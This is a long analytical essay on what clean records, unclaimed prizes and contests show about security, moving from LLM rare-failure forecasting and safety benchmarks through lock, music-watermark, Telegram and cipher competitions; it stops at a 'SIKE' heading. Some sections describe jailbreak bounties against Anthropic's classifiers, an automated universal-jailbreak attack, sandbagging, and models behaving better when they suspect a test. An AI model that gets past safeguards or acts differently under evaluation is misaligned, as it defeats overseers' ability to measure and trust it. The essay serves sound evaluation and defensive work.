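Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the riskiest requests the logarithm of S is close to a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend it. On such a line, the top score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a score of −2, and the riskiest in 1,000 has −1.5. The line then puts the riskiest in 100,000 at −0.5. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.06%, 1.1% and 19%. A test of 1,000 requests might well produce no harmful answers, but the developer would still have a warning from the line.

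To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to predict the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the prediction with the true maximum. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When 900 requests were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

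Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of these tests counted only one particular sentence as harmful, because the probability of a fixed text takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere in them. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

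Three limits of the design matter most for security. The test requests came from the same source as the later ones, the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model, and the forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts with a toxicity label and measured risk as the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the true worst case for all eleven models.

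They explain that the line has to stay straight far beyond the data, and that the test has to include the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures. In one of their experiments, strong attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no way of drawing the line will help.

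Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its worst failures fall on the line. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. In their test of whether a model leaks a password, for instance, the score covered only the first word-piece of the reply, so they also checked longer replies and found no leaks.

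Another approach makes the rare failures common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe twin, which gives harmful answers far more often. They sample from the twin and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{twin}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

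Here x<sub>i</sub> is the i-th sampled answer, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The estimates match those from ordinary sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. But each estimate applies only to the exact wording of a request, and harmless-looking rewrites sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

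At still lower probabilities, the estimation methods become unreliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares ways of estimating how often very small models output a particular word-piece, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for a triggering input often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which repeats the mistake of reading a clean record as proof of safety. Another method tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring rule penalized underestimates, so even ranking risk estimators requires first deciding which errors are worse.

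### What safety benchmarks report

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 published safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already understand, and only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. For 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

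The review found that 94% of the benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but most do so with a disclaimer, and Yu and colleagues describe the typical result as a single number without a confidence interval. The share of benchmarks that measure uncertainty must therefore be far lower. Beyer and colleagues likewise found that researchers on jailbreaks rarely report uncertainty, although it can change the conclusion. If Guan and colleagues (2024) had relied on public data sets alone, some of their key results would have been inconclusive at the usual 5% level.

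Yu and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use, and adding a safety margin as engineers do for bridges. That is sensible for attacks the benchmark leaves out, but the failure rate can't be a lower bound for every use. A benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests may well show a higher failure rate than the model has with ordinary users, who seldom send any. They also suggest combining the failure rate on each kind of request with an estimate of how often people send it, which deals with this problem better. They show that two systems with similar benchmark scores can then differ tenfold in risk.

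### When the model suspects a test

Unlike a digit reader, a language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, or at least guess. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 publications critical of benchmarks, lists "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on a test on purpose, among the newer concerns. Researchers have shown that developers can program a model to do this. On a safety test, the concern is instead that a model behaves better than it would in use.

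In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

The effect on a clean record could be large. Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials, suspects a test in 90% of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 trials then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound on that failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. This is the pessimistic case, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and still act as it would have anyway. A count of voiced suspicions does not show how often suspicion changes what the model does.

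### Herley's argument about defences

The difference between having a clean record and being secure also affects decisions about which defences to keep. Herley starts from the premise that one successful attack proves a system insecure, but no observation proves it secure.

To refute the claim that a password needs at least eight characters to be safe, somebody would have to show that a shorter password is safe, meaning that no attacker will ever guess it, and nobody can observe that. But an attacker can refute the claim that eight characters are *enough* by guessing an eight-character password. New attacks can therefore justify adding a defence, but no observation can justify removing one, so defences only "ratchet upward", as Herley puts it.

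The weaker claim that a defence improves security is almost as hard to refute. If people with and without it fare equally well, its supporters can reply that it makes no difference until the attack it guards against occurs. That attack may also be too rare for a comparison. If it hits one user in a million each year, a study would need to follow millions of users for several years.

Herley's examples show the burden this creates. Experts tell people to use a different password for every account. For 100 accounts with strong random passwords, that means remembering as much information as the first 1,362 decimal places of pi contain. There is also no good way to decide which advice to drop. When researchers asked 231 security experts to rate common recommendations, their ratings varied widely.

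*Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a more hopeful view. It draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to propose that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories and mathematical theorems do. This works for claims that a defence is sufficient, where each break shows what to repair. It does not answer Herley, who objects to claims that a defence is necessary, for which counterexamples never appear.

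A stated threat model is a better answer to the complaint. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot needs an output filter to withstand testers who have forty hours, an ordinary user account and a list of ten forbidden questions. The company can switch the filter off and let such testers try. If some of them get their answers, and none do with the filter on, the test supports the company's claim. If they all fail without the filter, it was not necessary against them. Herley accepts that a claim becomes testable once it specifies the conditions under which the defence should make a visible difference. Vague conditions, such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", make the claim untestable again because nobody can establish that they have been met.

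So the ratchet comes from open-ended claims, and a company can avoid it by specifying the attacker, the budget and the time. The company still can't observe whether future attackers will stay within those limits. It also needs enough testers, because if twenty try the chatbot without the filter and all fail, the success rate of such testers could still be as high as 14%.

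## What an unclaimed prize shows

The rule of three needs a count of trials, which an open challenge usually can't provide. Whether an unclaimed prize means the target is secure depends on what people did while it was on offer, and the company that offered it seldom knows. Even so, the company often concludes that the target must be secure.

### The lock in Bramah's window

The London locksmiths Bramah & Co. displayed a padlock in their Piccadilly shop window for decades, and on a board beside it they offered 200 guineas (£210) to "the artist who can make an instrument that will pick or open this lock". Popular histories say the challenge began in 1790, but the Science Museum Group's *Bramah padlock and key*, a catalogue entry, dates the lock to 1801.

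Alfred Charles Hobbs, who was in London to represent an American lockmaker at the Great Exhibition, took up the offer in 1851. Three arbitrators gave him thirty days alone with the lock. He began on 24 July and showed them the open lock on 23 August, after spending 51 hours in the room over 16 days. (*Lock*, an article in the 1860 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, gives 19 hours.) The arbitrators awarded him the money, and Bramah & Co. paid under protest. The firm complained that nobody had watched him work, and that he had screwed a fixed apparatus to the wood around the lock, which a burglar could not have done to an iron door without being discovered. It later added that the old lock was worse made than the ones it now sold.

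The prize had gone unclaimed for half a century before Hobbs, but only one person is known to have tried for it in that time. *Spectacles of Security* (Churchill, 2015), a history of Victorian lock-picking contests, lists one earlier contestant, an unidentified mechanic who failed after a week in 1817. Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* prints an account that does not mention him and describes the lock as hanging in the window "without an experiment having been attempted".

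Meanwhile, somebody was picking Bramah's ordinary locks for a living. A newspaper advertisement offered the service to customers who had lost their keys, and Bramah's firm changed its design to prevent the picking. Hobbs took the method further than others had thought possible, but he did not have to invent it, because the *Britannica* had printed it about twenty years before he arrived.

Hobbs disproved the claim that nobody could open the lock without its key. But shopkeepers were worried about burglars, who would not get the 16 undisturbed days that Hobbs had. Churchill reports that Price examined 36 safe-breakings in the 1860s and found only two in which the thieves had picked the lock. In a famous London burglary of 1865, the thieves forced open the door of a jeweller's safe with metal wedges and left the lock alone. The contests had tested picking more severely than any thief would,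 but they had not tested whether a door could be forced with wedges.

Failed attempts were just as easy to misread. In 1854 Hobbs had 24 hours to open a lock by Edwin Cotterill of Birmingham and failed. Eight years later, Cotterill was still saying it was too late to dispute the security of his locks. According to the *Britannica* article, the trial had shown only that Hobbs was taken by surprise, because he was expecting an older model. Hobbs claimed in 1859 to have picked a Cotterill lock in private, and Cotterill replied that the lock was a poor specimen.

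### Schneier's argument

By the 1990s, software companies were making similar offers for their firewalls and ciphers. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) criticized the practice in "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests", an essay in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*. He gave three reasons why surviving a contest is weak evidence of security.

*The rules are unfair.* Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the whole design and may have seen some messages in both plain and encrypted form. They also count partial results, such as an attack that is too slow to use but faster than the design should allow. Many contests supply only an encrypted file, keep the method secret and accept only the original message as a solution. The designers of a cipher called FEAL ran such a contest in the mid-1980s, and nobody won. Researchers later broke FEAL repeatedly, using several methods.

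*Nobody controls the analysis.* When a prize goes unclaimed, the organiser knows only that no one has won. If ten people each spent 100 hours on the target, their work may not amount to 1,000 hours of useful testing, because they may all have tried the same things and may not have been competent.

*The prize is a poor incentive.* Schneier estimated that a competent cryptanalyst charges $125 an hour, a figure he called conservative. At that rate, $10,000 pays for two weeks, which is too short even to read through the code, and $100,000 pays for 20 weeks. The analyst also risks finding nothing, finishing second, or getting into a dispute with an organiser who doesn't want to pay. Good analysts can earn a fee for the same work elsewhere, or analyse a system that lets them publish a paper.

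*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, a short reply on a mailing list, added that someone who finds a flaw before a product ships may keep it secret and use it later, when there is more to gain than the prize. Schneier had already raised this possibility. If he offered $10,000 to anyone who stole a book from a shelf in his house, a burglar might get in, look around and decide to come back when there was something better to take.

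He concluded that people should judge a system by how much analysis it has had. That is a sound standard. He also wrote that the contest in his example "proved nothing", but evidence can be useful without being proof. Two later contests show how much a contest's details matter.

### The SDMI music challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music and technology companies, wanted to stop music players from playing pirated songs. In September 2000 it offered the public a $10,000 prize for defeating each of six candidate technologies. Four were watermarks, inaudible signals hidden in the music. To defeat one, an entrant had to remove the signal from a song without audibly damaging it. The challenge lasted about three weeks and drew 447 submissions.

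According to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000), SDMI's executive director, Leonardo Chiariglione, said three technologies had apparently survived the hacker test. A vendor had withdrawn a fourth. Entrants had beaten the other two, but the judges could not reproduce one of those attacks on other songs. SDMI's final count, according to HITS Daily Double's *SDMI Awards Computer Hackers*, was two successful entries, both against the same technology.

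In *Reading Between the Lines*, however, Craver, McGregor and colleagues from Princeton, Rice and Xerox reported defeating all four watermarks, and SDMI's automatic checker had confirmed each success. To collect the prize they would have had to sign away the right to discuss their findings, so they declined it. They understood that SDMI then stopped treating them as entrants. SDMI also used expert listeners as well as the checker, and Craver and colleagues accepted that people still disputed whether the sound quality of some of their files was good enough to pass.

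It was nearly impossible for entrants to defeat the two technologies that were not watermarks. The automatic checker for one of them rejected even SDMI's own correct examples as "invalid", and SDMI never repaired it. For the other, entrants received no music to study. Chiariglione said that the survivors included approaches other than watermarking, so at least one of these two must have been among them, but its survival was almost no evidence that it was secure.

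SDMI also withheld information that any pirate would have had. The *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge* (2000), which Axel Horns forwarded to a cryptography mailing list, points out that anyone who bought an SDMI player could have used it to check attacks faster than the contest's website did. Schneier (2001) adds in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied* that one skilled person was enough to defeat the scheme, because that person could post unprotected songs online, or a program for removing the protection.

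SDMI caused some of the silence itself. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports that in April 2001 SDMI's lawyer warned the team that it could face legal action if it disclosed what it had learned. The team still presented its paper that August. If it had kept quiet, as a more timid group might have, the public record would have shown one broken technology out of five.

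### Telegram's contests

The messaging company Telegram disclosed far more. In December 2013 it offered $200,000 to anyone who could decipher a secret email address that one user, "Paul", sent to another every day. The Next Web's *Secure messaging app Telegram offers $200,000 to the first person* (2013) reported that Pavel Durov, the company's backer, put up the money. Contestants had Paul's complete encrypted traffic, a description of the encryption system and the app's source code. Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ* claimed only that either somebody would find a flaw or the company would get "indirect evidence that decrypting our traffic is no easy task".

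Within days, a user of a Russian technology site found a serious flaw in Telegram's "secret chats," which are supposed to be unreadable even to the company. Whoever controlled Telegram's server could eavesdrop on the chats, and the two people talking would still see matching keys when they checked for an eavesdropper. The flaw could not have won the prize, because contestants could watch the traffic and send altered packets to the server but could not act as the server. Telegram's *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013) announced a $100,000 reward anyway. If the company had kept strictly to its rules, the flaw would have earned nothing and the contest would still have ended without a winner.

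The first contest did end that way. For the second, Telegram raised the prize to $300,000 and let contestants act as the server. Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* reported in early 2015 that nobody had won it either. That December, the cryptographers Jakob Jakobsen and Claudio Orlandi showed in *On the CCA (in)security of MTProto* that Telegram's protocol failed a standard definition of secure encryption. An attacker could turn one encrypted message into a different one that decrypted to the same text. The attack did not reveal the text, so it would not have won a prize, but it is the sort of partial result that Schneier said contests ignore.

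Telegram replaced the protocol in 2017. *Four Attacks and a Proof for Telegram* (Albrecht, Mareková and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive study of how the new version encrypts messages. It reported four attacks. One, which changed the order of a user's messages on their way to the server, was trivial to carry out, while the other three were difficult or mainly theoretical. The paper also proved a slightly modified version secure under assumptions that nobody had studied before. *Analysis of the Telegram Key Exchange* (Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) proved the security of a model of the step in which the app and the server agree on keys.

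No prize prompted the 2022 study. In *Four cryptographic vulnerabilities in Telegram*, a university announcement, Martin Albrecht explains that protesters in Hong Kong had relied on the app, which "had not received a security check from cryptographers". By then Telegram had run two contests offering a combined half a million dollars.

### How much silence is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference. Let p be an observer's belief, before the contest, that the design is secure. Let d be the chance that the contest would expose the design if it were breakable. A secure design always produces silence, and a breakable one produces it with probability 1 − d. After a contest that nobody wins, the belief should therefore be

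$$P(\text{secure}\mid\text{silence}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

Suppose an observer is initially 50% confident that a design is unbreakable. An unclaimed prize raises that confidence to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, if the contest had a 20% chance of exposing a breakable design, and to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, if the chance was 90%.

| Chance that the contest exposes a breakable design | Belief after silence, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
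|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 12% | 56% | 92% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 90% | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

The size of the prize and the length of the contest matter only through d, which is roughly the product of three chances: that somebody capable makes a serious attempt, that this person finds a break within the rules and the time allowed, and that the break then becomes public. Even if these are 50%, 60% and 70%, d is only 21%.

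Schneier's objections can be expressed in terms of this product. A small prize lowers the chance of a serious attempt, and unfair rules lower the chance that it succeeds. Silent breakers limit d no matter what else the organiser improves. If half of those who could break the design would keep the break to themselves, d can't exceed about 50%, and an unclaimed prize can't raise an even prior above 67%. Because the analysis isn't controlled, the organiser can't estimate d at all.

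Repeating a weak contest helps if each round brings new people with new ideas. If each contest has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that exists, ten independent contests that find nothing would raise the probability that there is no flaw from 50% to about 90%. If the same people come back and try the same things, the later rounds add very little evidence.

The calculation also depends on what "secure" means. FEAL's unclaimed prize may have been mild evidence that the cipher resisted the attacks the contest allowed. The attacks that broke it needed more than the file on offer, so for them d was zero and the unclaimed prize was no evidence. Schneier's "proved nothing" is right for those attacks, but too strong for a contest with open rules, known participants and many hours of skilled work.

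### When the attack is already known

Schneier exempted two series of contests from his criticism, both run by the company RSA. These contests measured how much computing a known attack takes, so they did not depend on anyone finding a new flaw.

RSA's encryption method relies on a large public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number can read the messages. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message protected by a 129-digit number, with a $100 prize and an estimate that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored the number in 1994, after eight months of computing. The company had meanwhile published a list of such numbers of increasing size. A 155-digit number on the list was factored in 1999, when many commercial systems still used keys of that length, and the solvers of a 193-digit one won $20,000 in 2005.

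The other series concerned DES, then the US government's encryption standard. DES has 2<sup>56</sup> possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. Everyone knew that trying them all would find the right one, and the contests showed how long the search took.

| DES contest | Winner | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Volunteers' computers, linked over the internet | 96 days |
| Early 1998 | A larger volunteer network | 39 days |
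| July 1998 | A purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | The machine and the network together | 22 hours |

After July 1998, anyone who relied on DES knew what an attacker would have to spend. Even an unclaimed prize in such a series is informative, because engineers can calculate the work needed to factor a larger number and compare it with the available computing power. In Schneier's view, these contests succeeded because researchers were already interested in factoring and key searches and the contests drew attention to their work, not because of the prize money.

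Such a contest can't measure how likely someone is to find a better method. The estimate of 40 quadrillion years was wrong mainly because mathematicians found faster ways to factor.

Schneier also thought it fair to reward the best analysis, whatever it achieved. His company offered $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, its entry in the US government's contest to choose a replacement for DES. A prize like that gets paid even if nobody breaks the cipher, and the winning paper shows how far the analysts got.

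### Paying for every flaw

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each security flaw they report. It avoids some of the defects of a one-off contest because it has no deadline, usually sets no single goal, and still pays others who find different flaws after the first. Telegram now runs one, with rewards from $100 to $100,000 or more.

Schneier's *Bug Bounties Are Not Security* (2005) called bounties a reasonable addition to a security programme but no substitute for hiring testers. They have since proved good value in that role. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that over about three years Google had paid some $580,000 for 501 flaws in its Chrome browser, and Mozilla some $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Each programme cost about as much as one extra member of the browser's security team. These results suggest that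 skilled people do respond to prizes, at least when a finder can expect to be paid. But they cover only the flaws that were found. A month without reports, like a contest without a winner, could mean that there was little to find or that nobody looked hard enough.

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Stuart Schechter suggested judging a system by the market price of a new vulnerability in it, so that even a period without claims provides a measurement. If a company publicly offers $50,000 for any serious flaw and gets no takers, finding and selling one presumably costs more than that. If somebody sells one for $60,000, it costs no more than $60,000. The company can raise its offer until a seller appears, so it doesn't have to guess whether the prize was large enough, and customers can then compare products in dollars.

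However, a company's public offer may go unclaimed because a criminal or a government pays more for the flaw. Prices also depend on demand. In 2019 the exploit broker Zerodium offered $2.5 million for the most valuable kind of attack on Android phones and $2 million for the iPhone equivalent. The gap may reflect how hard the phones were to attack, how many such attacks the broker already had, or what its customers wanted. A price also applies only to the next flaw to come to market, so it gives no upper limit on how many remain.

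### Anthropic's classifiers

The AI company Anthropic has run one of the best-documented contests of this kind. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers, mainly to stop it from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

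*Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues in January 2025, describes the first test. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype over two months and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The company estimated that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

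The prototype also refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and opened it to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions. Two days in, the company began offering $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held about 300,000 conversations. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

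The bounty and the public demonstration tested different systems, and the second had been loosened to let more harmless questions through, so the demonstration did not refute the bounty result. But that result was weaker than it sounded. If hours of effort are treated as independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours after 3,000 hours without a success. The demonstration produced one in 3,700 hours, well below that limit. A system that yields one every 3,700 hours on average has about a 44% chance of going 3,000 hours without one. So d was about 56% for a weakness of that size, and an even prior that the system had no such weakness should have risen only to 69%.

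An hour of an expert's time may be worth a hundred hours of beginners' time. The average participant in the bounty spent about 16 hours, whereas $15,000 would have paid for 120 hours even at Schneier's 1998 rate. Still, Anthropic could report how many people had tried and for how long, which Bramah never could. It also said in its announcement that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, but argued that the remaining ones would take far more effort to find. A record of hours can support that claim, and rankings by cost of attack build on the same idea.

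Later versions have had a mixed record. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported a system that used less compute and refused fewer harmless requests. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours, but no universal jailbreak. The following month, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* described an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

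## Choosing a winner among unbroken ciphers

The organiser of an open challenge seldom knows whether anyone competent has attacked the target. A cipher competition solves part of this problem by getting the designers to attack each other's ciphers. Anyone may submit a cipher. The organisers publish the entries, and cryptographers try to break them and publish what they find. After each stage, the organisers drop the broken and less promising designs so that analysts can concentrate on the rest. Several unbroken ciphers usually remain at the end, and the organisers have to choose among them.

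### The Advanced Encryption Standard

IBM designed DES, the cipher in RSA's key-search contests, through a much less open process in the 1970s. Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic competitions*, quotes an internal history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US eavesdropping agency, which records that the NSA worked with IBM on the design and tried to get the key cut from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, which was short enough for contestants in the late 1990s to try every key.

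In 1997, NIST invited anyone to submit designs to replace DES, provided that the designs were public and free to use worldwide. NIST later explained that competitions "can focus the attention of cryptographers around the world". In 2013, leaked documents revived suspicions that the NSA had planted a weakness in Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST had standardised without a competition. An advisory committee then urged NIST to hold open competitions where appropriate.

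Fifteen ciphers from twelve countries entered the contest for the new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in August 1998. Within a year, cryptanalysts had publicly broken five of them. In August 1999 NIST named five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. Comments closed nine months later, and in October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

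NIST's selection team considered ranking the finalists by a numerical score, as a leaderboard would, but decided against it. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) gives three reasons: many of the criteria were subjective, the public did not agree on how to weight them, and a scoring system devised without much public discussion would have looked unfair. The team instead made an overall assessment, with security as the main concern.

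### Rijndael and Serpent

All five finalists scramble a block of data by repeating a similar step, called a round, many times. Cryptanalysts usually start by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The security margin is the gap between the number of rounds the best known attack can break and the number in the full design. A 32-round cipher has a large margin if the best known attack breaks only nine rounds.

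In its final report, NIST wrote that Rijndael appeared to have an "adequate" security margin and Serpent a "high" one, but it chose Rijndael. According to Bernstein, NIST's only complaints about Serpent were about performance.

Bernstein argues that nobody can reliably measure how secure an unbroken cipher is. A security margin reflects only known attacks, and a round of one cipher is not equivalent to a round of another. Speed is much easier to measure, so it tends to decide between entries that all look secure. He finds this pattern in most of the competitions he reviews, though he thinks it was less clear when NIST chose the hash function SHA-3.

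The AES figures also show how much a cipher's speed depends on the number of rounds its designer chose. Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, timed the candidates on a Pentium processor, then scaled the times to the smallest number of rounds he thought each cipher needed.

| Cipher | Rounds as submitted | Biham's minimum | Processor cycles per block, as submitted | Cycles per block at the minimum |
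|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | 10 | 8 | 1,276 | 1,021 |
| MARS | 32 | 20 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Serpent | 32 | 17 | 1,800 | 956 |

Serpent as submitted was 41% slower than Rijndael, but it was slightly faster when both ciphers were cut to the fewest rounds Biham considered secure. Its designers had added extra rounds for security, and the resulting loss of speed was part of the reason it lost the contest.

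Even the speeds were uncertain, and much of the difference came from how well each program was written. Twofish's designers got Rijndael down to 320 cycles on a Pentium, a quarter of Biham's figure, and another programmer got Serpent down to 800. CRYPTON, another entry, was faster than Rijndael in NIST's own tests but slower in the Twofish team's. NIST declined to list the fastest Serpent programs because finding them had taken about 1,000 hours of computer search, which is very little computing time for a cipher that the whole world may use for decades.

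Speed matters to security because people leave slow ciphers switched off. From 2015 Google required Android phones to encrypt their storage, but it exempted those on which AES ran too slowly. Cheap phones in that group got storage encryption only in 2019, with a different cipher that was more than five times as fast on a common low-cost processor. If Serpent, which was slower than AES, had become the standard, even more phones would presumably have gone unencrypted.

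In the 26 years since NIST chose Rijndael, nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. But many AES programs look up values in a table at positions that depend on the key, and an attacker who times these lookups can learn about the key. NIST and the designers had wrongly said that table lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks. Extra rounds like Serpent's would not have helped, since these attacks work on AES with any number of rounds.

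### How often a survivor is breakable

A cipher can pass every test and look sound for years while being insecure. MD5, a widely used method for computing short fingerprints of files, was insecure from its release in 1992, but researchers didn't announce the first full break until 2004. By 2010, malware called Flame was using a related attack that was new to the public.

Bernstein models late discoveries of this kind with a function p(M), the probability that somebody publicly breaks a new design within M months. Its limit p(∞) is the probability that anybody ever does. Suppose a contest lasts 36 months and then picks one of the unbroken designs at random. An entry survives with probability 1 − p(36), and it is breakable but survives anyway with probability p(∞) − p(36). The winner is therefore breakable with probability

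$$\frac{p(\infty)-p(36)}{1-p(36)}$$

Bernstein imagines 1,000 designs, of which cryptanalysts break 100 within 36 months and another ten by month 180. At least ten of the 900 designs that survive the contest are breakable, so the winner has at least a 10/900 chance, or about 1.1%, of being breakable. The chance could be higher because cryptanalysts may break more designs after month 180. Bernstein contrasts this with the care cryptographers take to prevent a 2<sup>−64</sup> chance that a user picks a weak key.

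This is the same calculation as for an unclaimed prize. In his example, the contest exposes 100 of at least 110 breakable designs, so the chance d that it exposes a given breakable design is at most 91%. Even a 1% risk after such a thorough search matters, because a single standard protects a large part of the world's data.

Picking the fastest survivor can raise the risk. Let p₁ be the same function for the faster half of the designs. If the contest has more than a few fast entries, at least one will almost certainly survive, and the winner is breakable with a probability close to

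$$\frac{p_1(\infty)-p_1(36)}{1-p_1(36)}$$

The fastest survivor is more likely to be breakable than a random survivor if fast designs are more prone to breaks after the contest. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 designs are fast, and that cryptanalysts break 60 of these during the contest and nine afterwards. The probability that the fastest survivor is breakable is then at least 9/440, or about 2%, compared with 1.1% for a random survivor. Breaks during the contest do not add to this risk, because the contest removes those designs.

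Nobody has the data to say whether fast designs fail late more often. It seems plausible, since a designer can gain speed by leaving out work that would have stopped an attack. But Bernstein acknowledges that the data might show the opposite, or that users might use a fast design's spare speed to run extra rounds and end up safer.

### Sixty-nine entries

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and the other public-key methods in common use. In 2016 NIST called for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, and in 2017 it posted 69 complete entries. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts the entries that researchers had broken by November 2023.

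| Group of entries | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first stage | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of these, advanced by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of these, dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

He called an entry broken if a published attack made it easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key, NIST's minimum. He judged the smallest version that the designers proposed in 2017 and ignored later repairs. When the literature left it unclear how much computation an attack needed, he counted the entry as unbroken. That last rule, if anything, makes the count of broken entries too low, while judging the smallest version raises it. For 20 of the 33 broken entries, somebody had demonstrated an attack or described one that was nearly instant. He classed the other 13 as broken based on estimates of the computation needed, some of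 which were close to the AES-128 threshold.

NIST advanced 26 candidates, but some were mergers. Bernstein traced them back to 28 of the original entries and left out two candidates whose designers had already changed them in ways that avoided known breaks.

In the last two rows, NIST's experts seem to have done worse than a random choice would have. If 12 of 48 designs are breakable, a random 28 would contain seven of them on average, and ten or more about 4% of the time. (Bernstein gives a probability below 1%, but that is the probability of both at least ten breaks among the 28 and no more than 12 among all 48.) The breaks were also not independent. One paper broke four closely related designs among NIST's ten failures, and another broke two more, so the ten failures came from only six attacks. There is therefore only weak evidence that NIST chose badly rather than had bad luck.

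Two explanations fit the numbers. NIST may have favoured faster candidates, which may tend to be weaker. Or cryptanalysts may have concentrated on the candidates that NIST kept, leaving breakable entries undetected among the 20 it dropped. If researchers broke six more of the dropped entries and none of the 28, the order would reverse. Bernstein suggests studying how cryptanalysts spent their time, which might distinguish between the explanations without waiting for new attacks. He is not a neutral observer, since he helped design several of the entries and has gone to court to get NIST's records of the project.

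The count also can't show how competitions compare with other ways of choosing a cipher, because all 69 designs were in the competition and Bernstein had no comparable group that companies or committees had chosen another way. A similar number of privately chosen designs might have a failure rate above 48% if as many experts attacked them. NIST also advanced candidates to the second stage so that people would keep attacking them, not to produce finished standards, and none of the ten that were broken has become a standard.

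### SIKE

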